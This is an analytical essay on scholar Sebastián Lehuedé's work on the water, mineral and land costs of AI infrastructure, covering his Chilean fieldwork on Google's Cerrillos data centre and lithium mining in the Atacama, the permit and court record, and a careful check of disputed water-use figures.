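# Sebastián Lehuedé on extraction and the environmental costs of AI infrastructure

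## Who Lehuedé is and what he means by extraction

Sebastián Lehuedé is a technology scholar who was raised in Chile and works in Britain. He studies what artificial intelligence (AI) takes from the places that supply its water, minerals, energy and land. He argues that this extraction and the communities it affects should be central to AI ethics and governance. His main evidence comes from Santiago residents who opposed a Google data centre and from Indigenous communities near lithium operations in Chile's Atacama Desert.

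Lehuedé is Lecturer in Ethics, AI and Society at King's College London. He earned his doctorate at the London School of Economics, and the Association of Internet Researchers gave him its dissertation award in 2022. According to his King's staff profile, *Dr Sebastián Lehuedé*, his earlier project, Scientific Data Colonialism, examined who governs the data that astronomical observatories produce in Chile. For his current project, AI's Nature, which is about AI and environmental justice, he has worked with urban, peasant and Indigenous communities in Chile and Colombia.

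Some of his affiliations are activist as well as academic. He belongs to Tierra Común, which one of the people behind it describes in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 15* (2026) as a collective for critical thinking about the "decolonization of data". He is also a member and supporter of the Just Cloud Network, which brings together people worried about data centres. The network was started by MOSACAT, the residents' group that has opposed the Google project in Santiago since 2019, and has had a grant through King's. Lehuedé therefore backs one side in a dispute he also studies. He is open about this, but it bears on how to read his fieldwork.

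### Decolonial thought and the AI value chain

Lehuedé works in decolonial thought, a Latin American school of theory. Most of South America became independent about two centuries ago, but decolonial writers hold that the inequalities of colonial rule outlived it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called this persistence "coloniality". In a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Lithium Extraction in the Atacama with Sebastián Lehuedé* (2024), Lehuedé said that these inequalities still shape which countries are rich and whose knowledge people treat as valuable. He also described the world economy, in rough terms, as a core of countries that extracts raw materials from a periphery and adds the value itself.

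That picture is older than the study of AI. Riofrancos (2020), in *Extractivism and Extractivismo*, traces it through the Latin American critique of *extractivismo*, an economy that exploits natural resources heavily, industrialises little and exports most of what it extracts. The critique owes much to dependency theory, an earlier school that attributed commodity exporters' troubles to their place in global capitalism. Dependency theorists wanted development and argued over how to achieve it, whereas the later critics reject it as a goal. Like Lehuedé, these critics begin with the communities beside the mines rather than with the nation or the working class.

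AI takes water and electricity from such communities. Most of its computing happens in data centres, buildings full of servers that store and process data and heat up as they run. Lehuedé told the technology blog Disconnect that operators commonly cool them by circulating water or by using air conditioning, which saves water but needs more electricity. He thinks companies choose by price. Water is cheaper in Chile, while in Europe, he said, they lean towards air. Data centres need electricity whichever method they use. Speaking to the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch for *With Google as My Neighbor, Will There Still Be Water?*, he cited a forecast that they would use 27 percent of Ireland's electricity by 2029.

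The AI value chain, meaning everything needed to make and run AI, extends from mines and factories through data centres to the finished device and then to electronic waste. Lehuedé's example is a smart speaker, which needs minerals and water at several stages before anyone uses it. He complains that technology companies cannot say where their minerals come from, probably because they do not know.

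Lithium goes into rechargeable batteries, including those of devices that run AI, but by Lehuedé's account the lithium boom in the Atacama began around 2014 with electric vehicles. Damage from lithium extraction is therefore evidence of the environmental costs of electric cars at least as much as those of AI.

### Resources, data, knowledge

Lehuedé uses "extraction" to mean a relationship in which one party sets all the terms, takes the benefit and disregards what local people want, not just the digging itself. An activist from the Lickan Antay, the Indigenous people of the oases and valleys around the Atacama salt flat, told him that extractivism "does not give back. It only takes."

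The clearest case of extraction is when a company takes water or minerals from a place and sells the product elsewhere, leaving local people with less to live on. Lehuedé adds that volume alone does not measure the loss, since a litre of water in England is not the same as a litre in a desert.

He then applies the word to data. The Atacama's clear skies have drawn observatories run mainly by US and European organisations, and the Chilean state helped attract them by granting exceptions from tax, labour and environmental rules. By 2021 the observatories were producing about 16.5 petabytes (16.5 million gigabytes) of data a year. Chile hoped to build an industry on this data through the Data Observatory, a partnership whose founding members included Amazon Web Services. *The Double Helix of Data Extraction* (2024) reports that Lickan Antay activists saw one observatory, the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter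 Array (ALMA), as an extractor of "the knowledge of the territory".

In 2002 the state granted ALMA the Chajnantor mountain, which is sacred ancestral land, and some community members protested before the two sides reached an agreement. When ALMA later laid gas pipelines, villagers from Toconao went to look and found that the works threatened 22 colonies of the chululo, a small rodent that lives only in the Atacama. The activists also said that ALMA had never tried to keep up a dialogue with them. Both conflicts were about land rather than who held the astronomical data, so the term "data extraction" describes them only loosely.

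Knowledge is the third thing outsiders can take, and Lehuedé relies on Indigenous women who made this argument before him. Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui, an Aymara thinker from Bolivia, says that ideas, like minerals, leave the South as raw material, and that northern universities turn them into finished theory. Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, a Michi Saagiig Nishnaabeg thinker in Canada, says that extraction strips away the relationships that gave a thing its meaning.

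### How this differs from data colonialism

Lehuedé's account of extraction partly overlaps with a better-known theory, "data colonialism". Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, use this term for the conversion of human life into data for profit. They insist that they mean it literally, and they regard the conversion as a new landgrab, on a par with the seizure of land and labour that began the old colonialism. Because the resource is everyday life, they argue, it can be seized anywhere, in London as easily as in Santiago.

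Lehuedé cites them with approval, but telescopes don't collect personal data. His idea of extraction includes stars, plant genes and activists' concepts, and it is tied to particular territories. The colonial history is also more immediate in his case. The Lickan Antay lived under the Incan and then the Spanish empire, and Chile annexed their land in 1883 and repressed their culture in the twentieth century.

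Critics object to the idea of data colonialism on several grounds. Segura and Waisbord argue that colonialism worked through brutal physical violence and data collection does not, and they prefer the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias concede the difference but reply that violence was only one colonial method, that colonizers later relied heavily on law and "scientific" data collection, and that the core of colonialism was a claim by a few to the world's resources. This answers only part of the objection, because colonial law and science came after conquest and had force behind them, and a person who signs up to a social network has not been through anything comparable.

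Another critique, *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, argues that the theory's idea of colonialism is essentialist and pays too little attention to material history, especially where China is concerned. Couldry and Mejias answer this kind of criticism by saying that a general theory need not assume that events run the same way everywhere, and that companies with global ambitions call for a global theory. That seems right, but it leaves others to study how events differ from place to place. *Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024) does some of this work, drawing on dependency theory and the region's own philosophers for what it presents as a more nuanced frame than data colonialism.

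The argument about violence applies less to Lehuedé because he relies more on the concept of extraction than on that of colonialism. He did, however, use "colonialism" in the title of his astronomy project.

### Why autonomía and not ownership

Western debates about data governance mostly concern ownership, access and control. The people Lehuedé interviewed about astronomy data worried instead about territory, and about observatories that took knowledge or resources and left little in the country. So he took up a word from Latin American activism, *autonomía*, which means a community's capacity to set its own aims and decide how to reach them, without outside imposition. He keeps the Spanish because "autonomy" carries a Western history. The term does not mean self-sufficiency, since everyone depends on others. He told The Good Robot that he understands *autonomía* as the opposite of extraction.

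The ALMA case shows what autonomía adds to data ownership. If Chile had owned all the data the telescopes produced, the observatory would still stand on Chajnantor, and the villagers would have had no more say over the pipelines. Autonomía concerns the decision to collect data, whereas ownership settles who holds the data afterward. Autonomía is difficult in its own way because communities disagree internally and somebody has to speak for them, while data ownership at least comes with courts and contracts.

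Digital sovereignty might look like a compromise, and governments like it. In *When friction becomes the norm* (2022), Lehuedé treated it as part of a wider political conflict over the circulation of data. In *An alternative planetary future?*, a 2024 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, he assessed three versions of it, those of the Chinese state, the European Union and Latin American civil society. He compared them with Walter Mignolo's "decolonial option", a future with several centres of power, no capitalism, and no ranking of humans above the rest of nature.

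The sovereignty frameworks made some progress towards this in international politics, but less on the economy and the environment. Lehuedé concludes that the Chinese and EU versions can make coloniality worse in some areas. He finds the civil-society version promising because it tries to claim sovereignty from below and to live peacefully with the environment, but he thinks it needs further development. His test decides much of the result in advance, because it requires states to give up capitalism and no large state could pass it. But his underlying question, whether sovereignty changes the system or only who profits from it, is a fair one to ask any government that wants its own data centres.

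### The double helix

Lehuedé has turned the same criticism on himself. For his doctorate he conducted 34 interviews in 2018 and 2019, with astronomers, data specialists, officials, business people and Lickan Antay activists. The activists, who were busy with lithium, gave him their time but told him plainly that neither astronomy nor its data was among their main concerns.

He came to think that he had been extracting too. He had planned the Indigenous interviews as background and had not expected to learn anything from them about data governance, although the decolonial theory he was using draws on Indigenous thought. In the end he gave the Lickan Antay idea of territory a whole chapter. He wondered whether he was chasing astronomy data because universities in rich countries were interested in "all things data". He could also see that the LSE would gain more from his thesis than the Lickan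 Antay would. The LSE, whose strategy slogan at the time was "Shape the world", could count the Atacama as part of its reach. The Council of Atacameño Peoples, an association of eighteen Lickan Antay communities, keeps an archive of research, but a jargon-filled thesis in English on a side issue was of little use to its members.

Lehuedé describes a "double helix of data extraction", named after the two strands of DNA. Companies, states and scientific bodies extract value from a place. Researchers then take the words and experience that people there use to resist, and build careers on them without helping the struggle. According to Lehuedé, this second extraction also harms the people there, because it weakens their ability to fight the first.

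Lehuedé asks critical scholars to practise "radical reflexivity". Reflexivity means examining how one's own position shapes one's research. The radical kind also covers money, jobs and institutions, which Rivera Cusicanqui calls the political economy of knowledge. In practice, a researcher should find out early which people are affected, ask whether the topic matters to them or mainly to the university, and consider who will be able to use the findings. He also recommends participatory action research, in which participants help define the questions and methods.

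He does not think any of this solves the problem. Exposing an injustice does not end it, and a scholar's confession does not narrow the gap between northern and southern institutions. Self-scrutiny also becomes less effective once it is routine. When a colleague at a conference welcomed reflexivity as a way to "move forward" quickly, Lehuedé thought it might mean moving backwards.

Lehuedé's example shows well enough that his priorities differed from the activists', and that he and the LSE stood to gain more than the activists did. There is much less evidence for the claim that the two strands reinforce each other. He words it conditionally and gives no instance in which his thesis helped ALMA or made resistance harder. He did act on what he heard, since AI's Nature covers lithium. Yet he told The Good Robot that the communities he now studies often do not use words such as "artificial intelligence",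 so his old worry about "all things data" also applies to a project on AI. He could fairly answer that the AI label helps bring their concerns to people who make rules.

### One word for three wrongs

Geographers and literary scholars have begun to question whether "extraction" still has a definite meaning. Szeman and Wenzel (2021), in *What do we talk about when we talk about extractivism?*, ask what analytic purpose the term serves now that it names every way of generating value for capitalism. Murrey and Mollett (2023), in *Extraction is not a metaphor*, see a risk in using it as a broad metaphor for many kinds of taking. Bridge (2023), in *Conclusion*, lists AI, data and research methods among the new uses, and warns that a term applied to everything is no help in distinguishing one case from another. He still defends the broad use because it connects distant cases and moves people to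 act, provided that someone also studies how each industry works. In mining, for instance, prices are often global while costs depend on the site, so firms compete to control the deposits that are cheapest to mine.

Lehuedé's three cases do not share a physical or economic mechanism. Water that a company pumps out and evaporates is lost to the place it came from, whereas an observatory's data can be copied without end and an activist still has her ideas after giving an interview for a doctoral thesis. In all three cases, though, an outsider sets the terms and keeps most of the gain. This similarity explains why the same people complained about both the mines and the telescopes. It is not much help in choosing a remedy, because measures such as limiting pumping or translating a thesis would each help in only one case.

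Simpson's definition of extraction includes taking without consent, which fits these cases poorly because the communities reached an agreement with ALMA and the activists agreed to talk to Lehuedé. The remaining reason to call them extraction is a lack of reciprocity, but Lehuedé does not say how much a company or a researcher would have to give back before the word stopped applying. The activists drew finer distinctions than he does. One of them called ALMA's extractivism "more superficial", and they considered lithium mining a much more serious case than the observatories.

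## What his fieldwork in Cerrillos and the Atacama found

After Lickan Antay activists told Lehuedé that lithium mattered more to them than telescopes, he made his next study about two disputes, one over lithium mining and the other over a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago. Lithium mining and data centres both use a great deal of water in dry places, and he regards both as parts of the AI value chain. In *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence*, Lehuedé (2024) uses the two disputes to develop an "elemental ethics", which judges AI by its effects on people's relations with water and other elements.

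MOSACAT began in 2019, when a group of residents, most of them women, read the environmental report Google had submitted and found a plan to use 169 litres of water per second during a drought. They had few allies at first. Chile's president supported the project, the mayor did not initially oppose it, and many neighbours, especially younger ones, were proud that Google had picked Cerrillos. The group handed out flyers at street markets, held rallies at the site and met Google's representatives.

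In the north, the Council of Atacameño Peoples opposes the pumping of brine, the salty groundwater that the companies SQM and Albemarle evaporate to obtain lithium. Brine is undrinkable, but Lehuedé cites ecological research to argue that life in the salt flat depends on it and that flamingos and algarrobo trees are already suffering.

### How he gathered and read the evidence

Lehuedé did his fieldwork in March and April 2022. He interviewed three MOSACAT members together at their headquarters. On the Council's side, he separately interviewed a former leader, a member of its research team and a schoolteacher known for her critical views. He joined MOSACAT on a World Water Day march in Santiago and, with its members, ran a public workshop called Data and Extractivisms. He also collected protest graphics from the group's Facebook page and used a video of the Council's appearance at the 2019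 UN climate conference in Madrid.

That makes six interviewees. For comparison, McClearn's *Diverting Water and Continuing Violence* (2026), a short workshop paper on water and digital infrastructure in Colombia, drew on four months of fieldwork and interviews with 29 people.

Lehuedé first used thematic analysis, which sorts what people said into recurring themes. He had already chosen water as his subject, so he looked for subthemes, the different ways people talked about it. He then did a material-semiotic analysis, which treats quotations and images as texts that can present a nonhuman thing as an actor or hide its part in events. For instance, drawing water as a woman on a poster presents it as an actor, unlike listing it as an input in an engineering table.

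Both choices affect the result, because the thematic analysis could not have shown that water was unimportant, and a researcher who looks for water's agency will tend to find some. But Lehuedé did not arrive with water in mind. He told The Good Robot that he had wondered at the march what a technology researcher was doing there, because nothing in his academic training had been about water. He noticed its importance in the interviews only when he analysed them.

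### Five findings about water

Lehuedé's first finding, "elemental framing", is that the activists deliberately chose water as their theme. MOSACAT's members knew about privacy and other complaints against technology companies. When Lehuedé asked whether they would ally with digital rights groups, one replied that such talk sounds like "you are seeing ghosts where there are none". Neighbours understand much faster what it would mean to be unable to flush the toilet, shower or wash their clothes. In the Atacama, the member of the Council's research team said people speak of "water mining", not lithium mining. He complained that a German government delegation wanted to make the whole lithium chain sustainable but had no solution for the water.

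This is the best supported of the five findings, because the activists were explaining their own tactics, which interviews capture well. There are signs of the same choice elsewhere. Norman, in *Imagining AI from the Margins*, reports as a preliminary finding that water is central to how grassroots groups in Europe talk about data centres. In the Colombian city of Popayán, McClearn saw a roadside sign claiming that mining uses as much water in an hour as a family uses in 20 years. Neither that sign nor a popular slogan on the Santiago march, "this is not a drought, this is a robbery", had anything to do with AI, but MOSACAT also used the slogan in Cerrillos. Some of the data centre activists had come from other environmental campaigns, and they seem to have used an existing language of water protest against Google. The ethics that Lehuedé describes is therefore probably older than the AI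 industry, and he says that centuries of struggle over territory inspired it.

The second finding, "elemental injustice", relies heavily on one MOSACAT graphic. The two o's in Google's logo form the eye sockets of a skull, whose hands close around a figure the activists call the "water woman". In the text, MOSACAT demands an end to the data centre and tells the reader to "free up the water". Lehuedé sees two complaints here, that Google would take what belongs to the community and that water itself ought to be free. He connects the second to the "rights of nature", a Latin American idea that rivers, land and other parts of nature should have legal rights. Chile's constitutional assembly was debating the idea at the time, and the march ended at the assembly's offices. His reading is plausible, but he quotes nobody from MOSACAT on what the slogan meant, and it could simply have meant leaving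 the water for residents.

The Council complains of injustice more explicitly. Lithium is supposed to help the world give up fossil fuels, and the researcher on the Council's team objected to having his people traded for that transition. He described a "slow death" at the salt flat and said the aquifers could take a century or more to recover. Lehuedé concludes that the Lickan Antay bear an unfair share of the harm and also have to live with a plan for saving the planet that other people made.

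"Elemental ignorance" means that neither group could find out how much groundwater there was. MOSACAT asked for a hydrogeological study to estimate how much water the local aquifer holds, but according to Lehuedé, neither the municipality, its water company nor Google acted on the request. The Council's former leader compared the salt flat to a sick person nobody has examined, who might be at the start of an illness or close to death. Lehuedé suspects "strategic ignorance", in which an industry benefits because nobody knows the facts, but he has no evidence that anyone avoided a study for that reason.

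MOSACAT also used the gap. One member described shocking neighbours by asking them to imagine water trucks, or having their water cut off from three to four every afternoon so that a company could keep running, and then told Lehuedé, "We do not have certainty." The quotation helps explain how the campaign won attention, but it isn't evidence that the taps would have run dry.

The fourth finding, "elemental disruption", applies only to the Lickan Antay, for whom water is sacred. The former leader described water as the veins of Mother Earth. Centuries ago, communities chose where to settle based on the water supply, and whole villages still spend two or three days a year cleaning the irrigation channels, a ritual that also maintains good relations with the ancestors, the land and the mountains. *Puri*, meaning water, is one of the few surviving words of Kunza, the language the communities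 are trying to recover. Lehuedé argues that lithium extraction disrupts this relationship with water. He gives good evidence that the relationship exists but less that it has been disrupted, since nobody he quotes says that a ceremony has lapsed or a particular channel has dried up.

The last finding, "elemental threat", concerns survival. MOSACAT's members feared losing their piped water, and one said it was sad to see "that you are worth nothing". The Council's former leader told the Madrid conference that mining had brought his people close to extinction, a word Lehuedé later used against those who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. For the schoolteacher, the danger was cultural as well as physical. She performs ceremonies to particular mountains and channels, and she was not sure she could be who she is anywhere else. People can lose such a way of life while still having enough water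 to drink, so measuring water use would not capture the loss.

### From the findings to an ethics

To turn these findings into an ethics, Lehuedé draws on the environmental philosopher David Macauley, who recommends thinking about water, air, fire and earth as a way to reconnect with the environment. People encounter the elements every day when they wash and breathe, whereas "nature" sounds remote. Lehuedé adds that an element can be different things to different people. A data centre operator may see water as a coolant, and a Lickan Antay elder may see it as a relative of the mountains. A company that treats water purely as an input takes some of the water and also imposes its own idea of what water is.

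This explains why he is wary of totals. His remark that a litre in England is not the same as a litre in the desert is partly about scarcity, which accountants can address by giving extra weight to water from dry basins. It is also about what water does in a particular place, such as bringing a village together to clean its channels, which no weighting captures. He says measurement still gives a general picture. He presented the argument at Cambridge in October 2023, and the host centre's account of the talk, CGHR's *Elemental Ethics for AI*, described it as expanding "counting carbon" approaches to sustainable AI.

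Lehuedé wants a company's obligations to depend on its position in the value chain and on the chain's effects in particular places. A battery maker and a firm that rents computing power would presumably have different duties towards the Atacama, although he does not spell them out. For the same reason, he prefers care ethics, which starts from who depends on whom, to utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total benefit. He argues that a utilitarian calculation, taken to an extreme, can justify ruining one place for a greater good that somebody far away has defined.

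Totals do have that weakness, but utilitarianism is an odd target here. Lehuedé calls it the prevailing form of moral reasoning in AI, yet by his own account the field's guidelines are mostly about accountability, privacy and fairness, none of which involves adding up benefits. Care ethics also leaves a hard case unresolved. People who breathe cleaner air because of electric buses depend on lithium too, and recognizing this does not settle how much their interests count against those of the Lickan Antay.

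Lehuedé argues that no system deserves to be called intelligent, ethical or sustainable if obtaining its resources disrupts "the elemental relations sustaining the planet". He says this is not a yes-or-no answer on AI. He wants designers to "look back" at the communities that make a system possible as well as forward to its users. As an example of better technology, he told The Good Robot about communities in Mexico that have built telecommunications networks around values such as autonomy.

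Taken literally, Lehuedé's test would rule out almost anything with a battery, including medical equipment. It works better as a general aim, but then somebody has to decide which disruptions are tolerable, and he doesn't say how. He is also suspicious of scientific thresholds because they allow damage to continue until it becomes irreversible.

The activists' words do not always match the ethics Lehuedé draws from them. MOSACAT's members talked to him about toilets and laundry. In *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos*, a separate decolonial study based on press reports and published testimony, García Domínguez (2025) quotes the group's co-spokesperson Tania Rodríguez calling water a scarce *recurso hídrico* (water resource). Even the former Council leader who spoke of the veins of Mother Earth said in the same answer that water "is the resource that allows you to live". People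 can evidently hold water sacred and also think of it as a resource. Lehuedé's milder claim, that water is more than a resource to these groups, fits what they said. His stronger claim, that water is an agent with needs of its own, fits the Lickan Antay elders much better than the Cerrillos activists, for whom the evidence is mainly a poster.

*Divergent Futures in a Damaged Territory* (2025), another interview study of the Google dispute, also describes the conflict as "ontological", meaning that the two sides disagree about what exists or what something fundamentally is. In this study, they disagree about what counts as progress, development and the future. This supports Lehuedé's view that the dispute was about more than the amount of water used, but not necessarily his view that it was about the nature of water.

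### When a community disagrees about water

Lehuedé writes that water can "need and want" different things in different contexts. The Council's disagreement over scientific monitoring is a good test of whether that idea can guide a decision. Its research team monitors water to hold the lithium companies to account. Some elders questioned the point of this, because they see even monitoring as interference and think it would be best to close off the ponds and let nobody in. The team member who told Lehuedé this had grown up in one of the communities and had an engineering degree. He passes the elders' view on to the state and the companies, but he would rather study the water.

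Both sides want to protect the same water, so asking what the water needs only restates their disagreement. Elemental ethics does not settle it either, because it requires outsiders to respect many ways of relating to water but has no rule for choosing among them. Lehuedé's complaint about ignorance favours the engineer because it calls for more hydrological study, but his refusal to wait for a scientific tipping point is closer to the elders' position.

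In practice, the Council has combined the two by doing the monitoring and reporting the objection. That seems a sensible compromise, but its authority comes from the Council, not the water. *Autonomía*, the community's capacity to set its own aims, is therefore the more useful of Lehuedé's two ideas here, since it at least identifies who should decide. Elemental ethics can help earlier, by ensuring that people consider options such as leaving the ponds alone. An environmental assessment that treated water only as a volume might leave that option out.

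### Whose views, and where AI comes in

Lehuedé acknowledges that the activists' views may not be those of their whole communities. Cerrillos was clearly divided, since 49 percent rejected the data centre in a non-binding local referendum and 38 percent approved it. He reports no interviews with residents who welcomed the project or with staff of Google or the lithium companies. His study can show why committed opponents objected and what water meant to them, but not how common their views were. It also does not measure harm, because its water figures come from activists, journalists and other researchers.

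Lehuedé also made the connection to AI himself. AI was not central to either group's activism, and he finished the fieldwork about seven months before the release of ChatGPT. The connection is reasonably direct for a Google data centre but looser for lithium, which goes into the batteries of phones and smart speakers, which then collect data. He told The Good Robot that these communities' ideas still belong in discussions of how to design and govern technology, and that scholars too often present such people only as victims. That is a fair reason to bring their ideas into AI ethics, but the ideas are about industries that take water, and people could form the same ones in response to a brewery or a copper mine.

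In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) reviews research on AI's material costs and credits Lehuedé with connecting data centres and lithium through the value chain and with identifying what the affected communities have in common. This is the part of his article that depends least on the interviews. She does not discuss his ethical argument. Her own cases are Argentina and Madagascar, and she examines mineral extraction alongside the poorly paid work of preparing data.

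Little published criticism addresses elemental ethics itself, but a similar project has drawn objections. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) discusses Lehuedé's article alongside a newer study that builds an AI framework from Māori and Navajo concepts. Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Indigenous data sovereignty in New Zealand, told Mongabay that non-Indigenous developers who write such frameworks are practising a form of digital colonialism. He also objected that the study reduced two distinct traditions to a generic category.

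Taiuru's criticism was not aimed at Lehuedé, who has a better defence than most because he interviewed the people concerned and quotes them at length. But Lehuedé is not Indigenous, and he chose the term "elemental ethics" to cover both Lickan Antay ritual and a Santiago protest poster. He does not report whether either group accepts the term.

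## What permits, court rulings and water figures show

The permit file and court record for the Cerrillos data centre contain much that Lehuedé's interviewees could not have told him, including how the state came to approve the project.

### From the first permit to Google's retreat

In July 2019 Chile's Environmental Assessment Service (SEA) began reviewing a US$200 million project from Dataluna, a Google subsidiary. It consisted of two data centre buildings on 23 hectares, with cooling towers supplied by three wells on the site. Two features other than its water use brought the project into the SEIA, Chile's environmental impact assessment system. The law professor Montes Cáceres, in *Gobernanza y paradigma de los data centers*, lists them as a power line above 23 kilovolts and 871 tonnes of diesel for backup generators, when the limit was 80 tonnes.

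Dataluna filed a declaration, a form of assessment for projects without significant environmental effects. In August, residents asked for a public participation process, but the SEA rejected the request as too late.

The later judgment of Santiago's environmental court, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), describes a disagreement inside the state about the water. Dataluna had modelled 30 years of pumping at a maximum of 169 litres per second, and the national water authority repeatedly asked for more information. On 31 January 2020 the authority objected that the model left out the aquifer's recharge, and it would not rule out that a 60-centimetre fall in well levels was a significant impact. The SEA asked it to clarify, and a week after objecting, the authority changed its position. Dataluna was using old water rights that it had moved to the site, and no one had owed Chile's fee for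 unused rights. The authority reasoned that someone had presumably been pumping the water already, so the data centre would change nothing. In the same letter, it called the company's hydrological information deficient and said that field data would be needed to confirm the conclusion. A regional commission approved the project on 24 February.

Nobody had checked the water authority's claim about the old rights. If it was correct, the data centre's water use would have replaced earlier pumping, and any comparison with household use would exaggerate its effect on the aquifer.

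According to EcoAméricas' *Data centers, chip plants raise green concerns*, the non-binding local vote persuaded Google to change the centre's cooling. The vote went 49 to 38 percent against the centre. Residents and the municipality also asked the SEA to annul the permit, and went to court when it refused.

In February 2022 Dataluna proposed replacing the cooling towers with air-cooled chillers, which would make the three wells unnecessary. The SEA replied in June that this change needed no assessment. The municipality then dropped its case because the centre would no longer use groundwater, and all but one of the residents withdrew too. The company argued that the remaining claimant, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, no longer had a valid complaint about water. The court disagreed, because the SEA's reply did not change the original permit, which still allowed pumping.

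On 26 February 2024 the court partially annulled the permit. It found the water authority's statements contradictory and poorly reasoned. It also held that such a vulnerable aquifer should be assessed under the worst conditions, including climate change, although it conceded that no rule then required this. According to Rappler, the court told Google to add climate change to the water assessment "if appropriate", given the possible change to the cooling system. In September 2024 Google decided not to continue with the original design, the local outlet La Batalla reported.

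The court ruled that the assessment was inadequate, but did not find that the centre would have dried up anyone's wells. The ruling also complicates Lehuedé's finding of elemental ignorance, because it cites official reports from 2011 and 2019 which found that demand on the aquifer exceeded the sustainable supply. In November 2019 the water authority closed the aquifer to new rights. The state knew the aquifer was overcommitted and approved the project without a reliable estimate of how much demand it would add, which seems worse than the general ignorance Lehuedé describes.

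### The revival in 2026

Google had still not built anything when Rüsberg (2026) interviewed two MOSACAT members in June for *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*. Gabriel Boric's government had drawn up Decree 17/2025, which took effect in January 2026. The decree raised the diesel storage limit from 80 to 1,000 tonnes, above the 871 tonnes in Google's 2019 design, and exempted high-voltage lines of up to two kilometres. Diesel storage and high-voltage lines were the two triggers that had brought the 2019 project into the SEIA.

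Parra's *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (2026) dates the new project to July. The project again costs US$200 million and has 63 air-cooled chillers and a 120-megawatt substation. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) gives the other figures that matter for the permit: the site would store 695.9 tonnes of diesel for 44 generators and have a 400-metre power line. The generators total 120.25 megawatts, far above the 3 megawatts at which a power plant needs an assessment, but the SEA accepted that they were only for backup and decided on 16 October that the project did not have to enter the SEIA.

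MOSACAT had tried to pre-empt this decision. In August it joined the Latin American Observatory of Environmental Conflicts (OLCA), two university centres and others in writing to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. They asked the Commission to demand an explanation from Chile, a much milder step than a lawsuit. Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*, quotes the letter's main argument, which is that the decree multiplied the four storage limits for hazardous substances by between 12 and 83 but left the limits on producing, disposing of and reusing them unchanged. Data centres only store fuel, so the storage limits were the only ones that applied to them.

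That pattern and the change to the power line rule suggest that the government wrote the decree for data centres. The pattern does not prove this, because other businesses also store flammable substances.

The letter also objects that a consultation with the SEA is now enough for Google, although the court found one insufficient in 2024. But in 2024 a permit for a water-cooled centre was still in force and the consultation could not change it, whereas the 2026 project is new and stays below the limits. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because the SEA decides a consultation on the company's own information, without public participation, and the letter says that third parties have no standing to challenge the result. Google must still follow other environmental rules and obtain other permits, but Parra says the state has given up the chance to study the effects beforehand and require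 mitigation or compensation.

In November MOSACAT and OLCA took their objections to the environment committee of Santiago's regional council. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that they warned of noise, local heat islands and diesel contaminating the aquifer. They asked the regional government to pay for an independent study. Parra adds that builders are putting up homes ever closer to the site. Nobody has measured these effects in Cerrillos because it has no data centre yet, and an assessment would have been the obvious way to predict them.

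### Is it a day or a year?

A flow of 169 litres per second is about 14.6 million litres a day, or a little over 180 litres for each of the 80,000 residents, roughly what a person uses at home. Lehuedé accordingly equates Google's demand with one day of the residents' consumption in the text of his article, but he also reproduces a MOSACAT bus-stop poster claiming that the centre would use the district's yearly water in a single day. He does not point out the discrepancy. His slide presentation for the UN trade body UNCTAD, *Data Centre Activism in Chile & Beyond*, repeats the poster's version: "One day = the whole Cerrillos in one year".

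The poster and the slide are wrong by a factor of about 350. The journalist Karen Hao made a larger mistake in her book *Empire of AI*, writing that the centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the population. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, noticed that her figures implied each resident used 0.2 litres a day, less than a person needs to drink. Undark (2025) describes Masley as the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington who had spent months questioning claims about AI and water.

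Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that labelled cubic metres as litres. In the correct units, residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, and the data centre at full draw would have used 5.33 billion litres a year, or 1.045 times as much. She corrected her sentence to read that the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". The faulty document does not by itself explain MOSACAT's poster, because with the wrong units one day of pumping would equal nearly three years of household use, not one year.

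The correct comparison was alarming enough for a campaign, since one building might have pumped as much water as all the homes in the district. But it uses the maximum. The 169 litres per second in the court's judgment is the *caudal máximo*, the highest flow, and data centres do not normally run at their limit. Masley says Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw the same amount per day and used about 20 percent of it. For Cerrillos he estimated 3.8 million litres a day, around a quarter of household use. A figure of 7.6 million litres a day, about half the maximum, also circulates, but neither Hao nor Masley relies on it.

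Hao kept the maximum because there is no agreed discount and because operators can ask for more later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48 percent increase for three data centres in Aragon, Spain. Masley's discount rests on a single site in another climate. The maximum is the right number for deciding whether to grant a permit, and the court also wanted the worst case. Something like Masley's estimate is better for describing what neighbours should expect in an ordinary year. Campaigners and scholars should say which figure they mean.

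Household use is an awkward measure of the threat to residents. Google would have pumped raw groundwater from its own wells rather than using the municipal pipes, so the centre could have affected residents through the aquifer they shared. The 60-centimetre fall in well levels, which no poster mentioned, is a better measure of that threat.

Masley also rejects Hao's view that data centre water use continues colonialism. He suggests seeing it as a trade where a country gives up a little water for more taxable industry. Lehuedé could answer that extraction depends on who sets the terms as well as on how much water is used, and the 2019 refusal to hold a participation process gives him some support. His answer would be more convincing without the exaggerated water figure.

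### Lithium and brine

Lehuedé reports two figures for water use in the Atacama and does not reconcile them. A member of the research team at the Council of Atacameño Peoples told him that lithium mining took almost 2,000 litres of water per second. Elsewhere he writes that the communities believe "mineral extraction" in the salt flat uses 4,100. The larger figure may include copper mining, which also draws on the region's water according to EcoAméricas, but his wording does not make this clear.

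At 2,000 litres per second, the pumps would bring up about 173 million litres a day, twelve times the maximum for Google's data centre in Cerrillos. At 4,100 litres per second, they would bring up 354 million.

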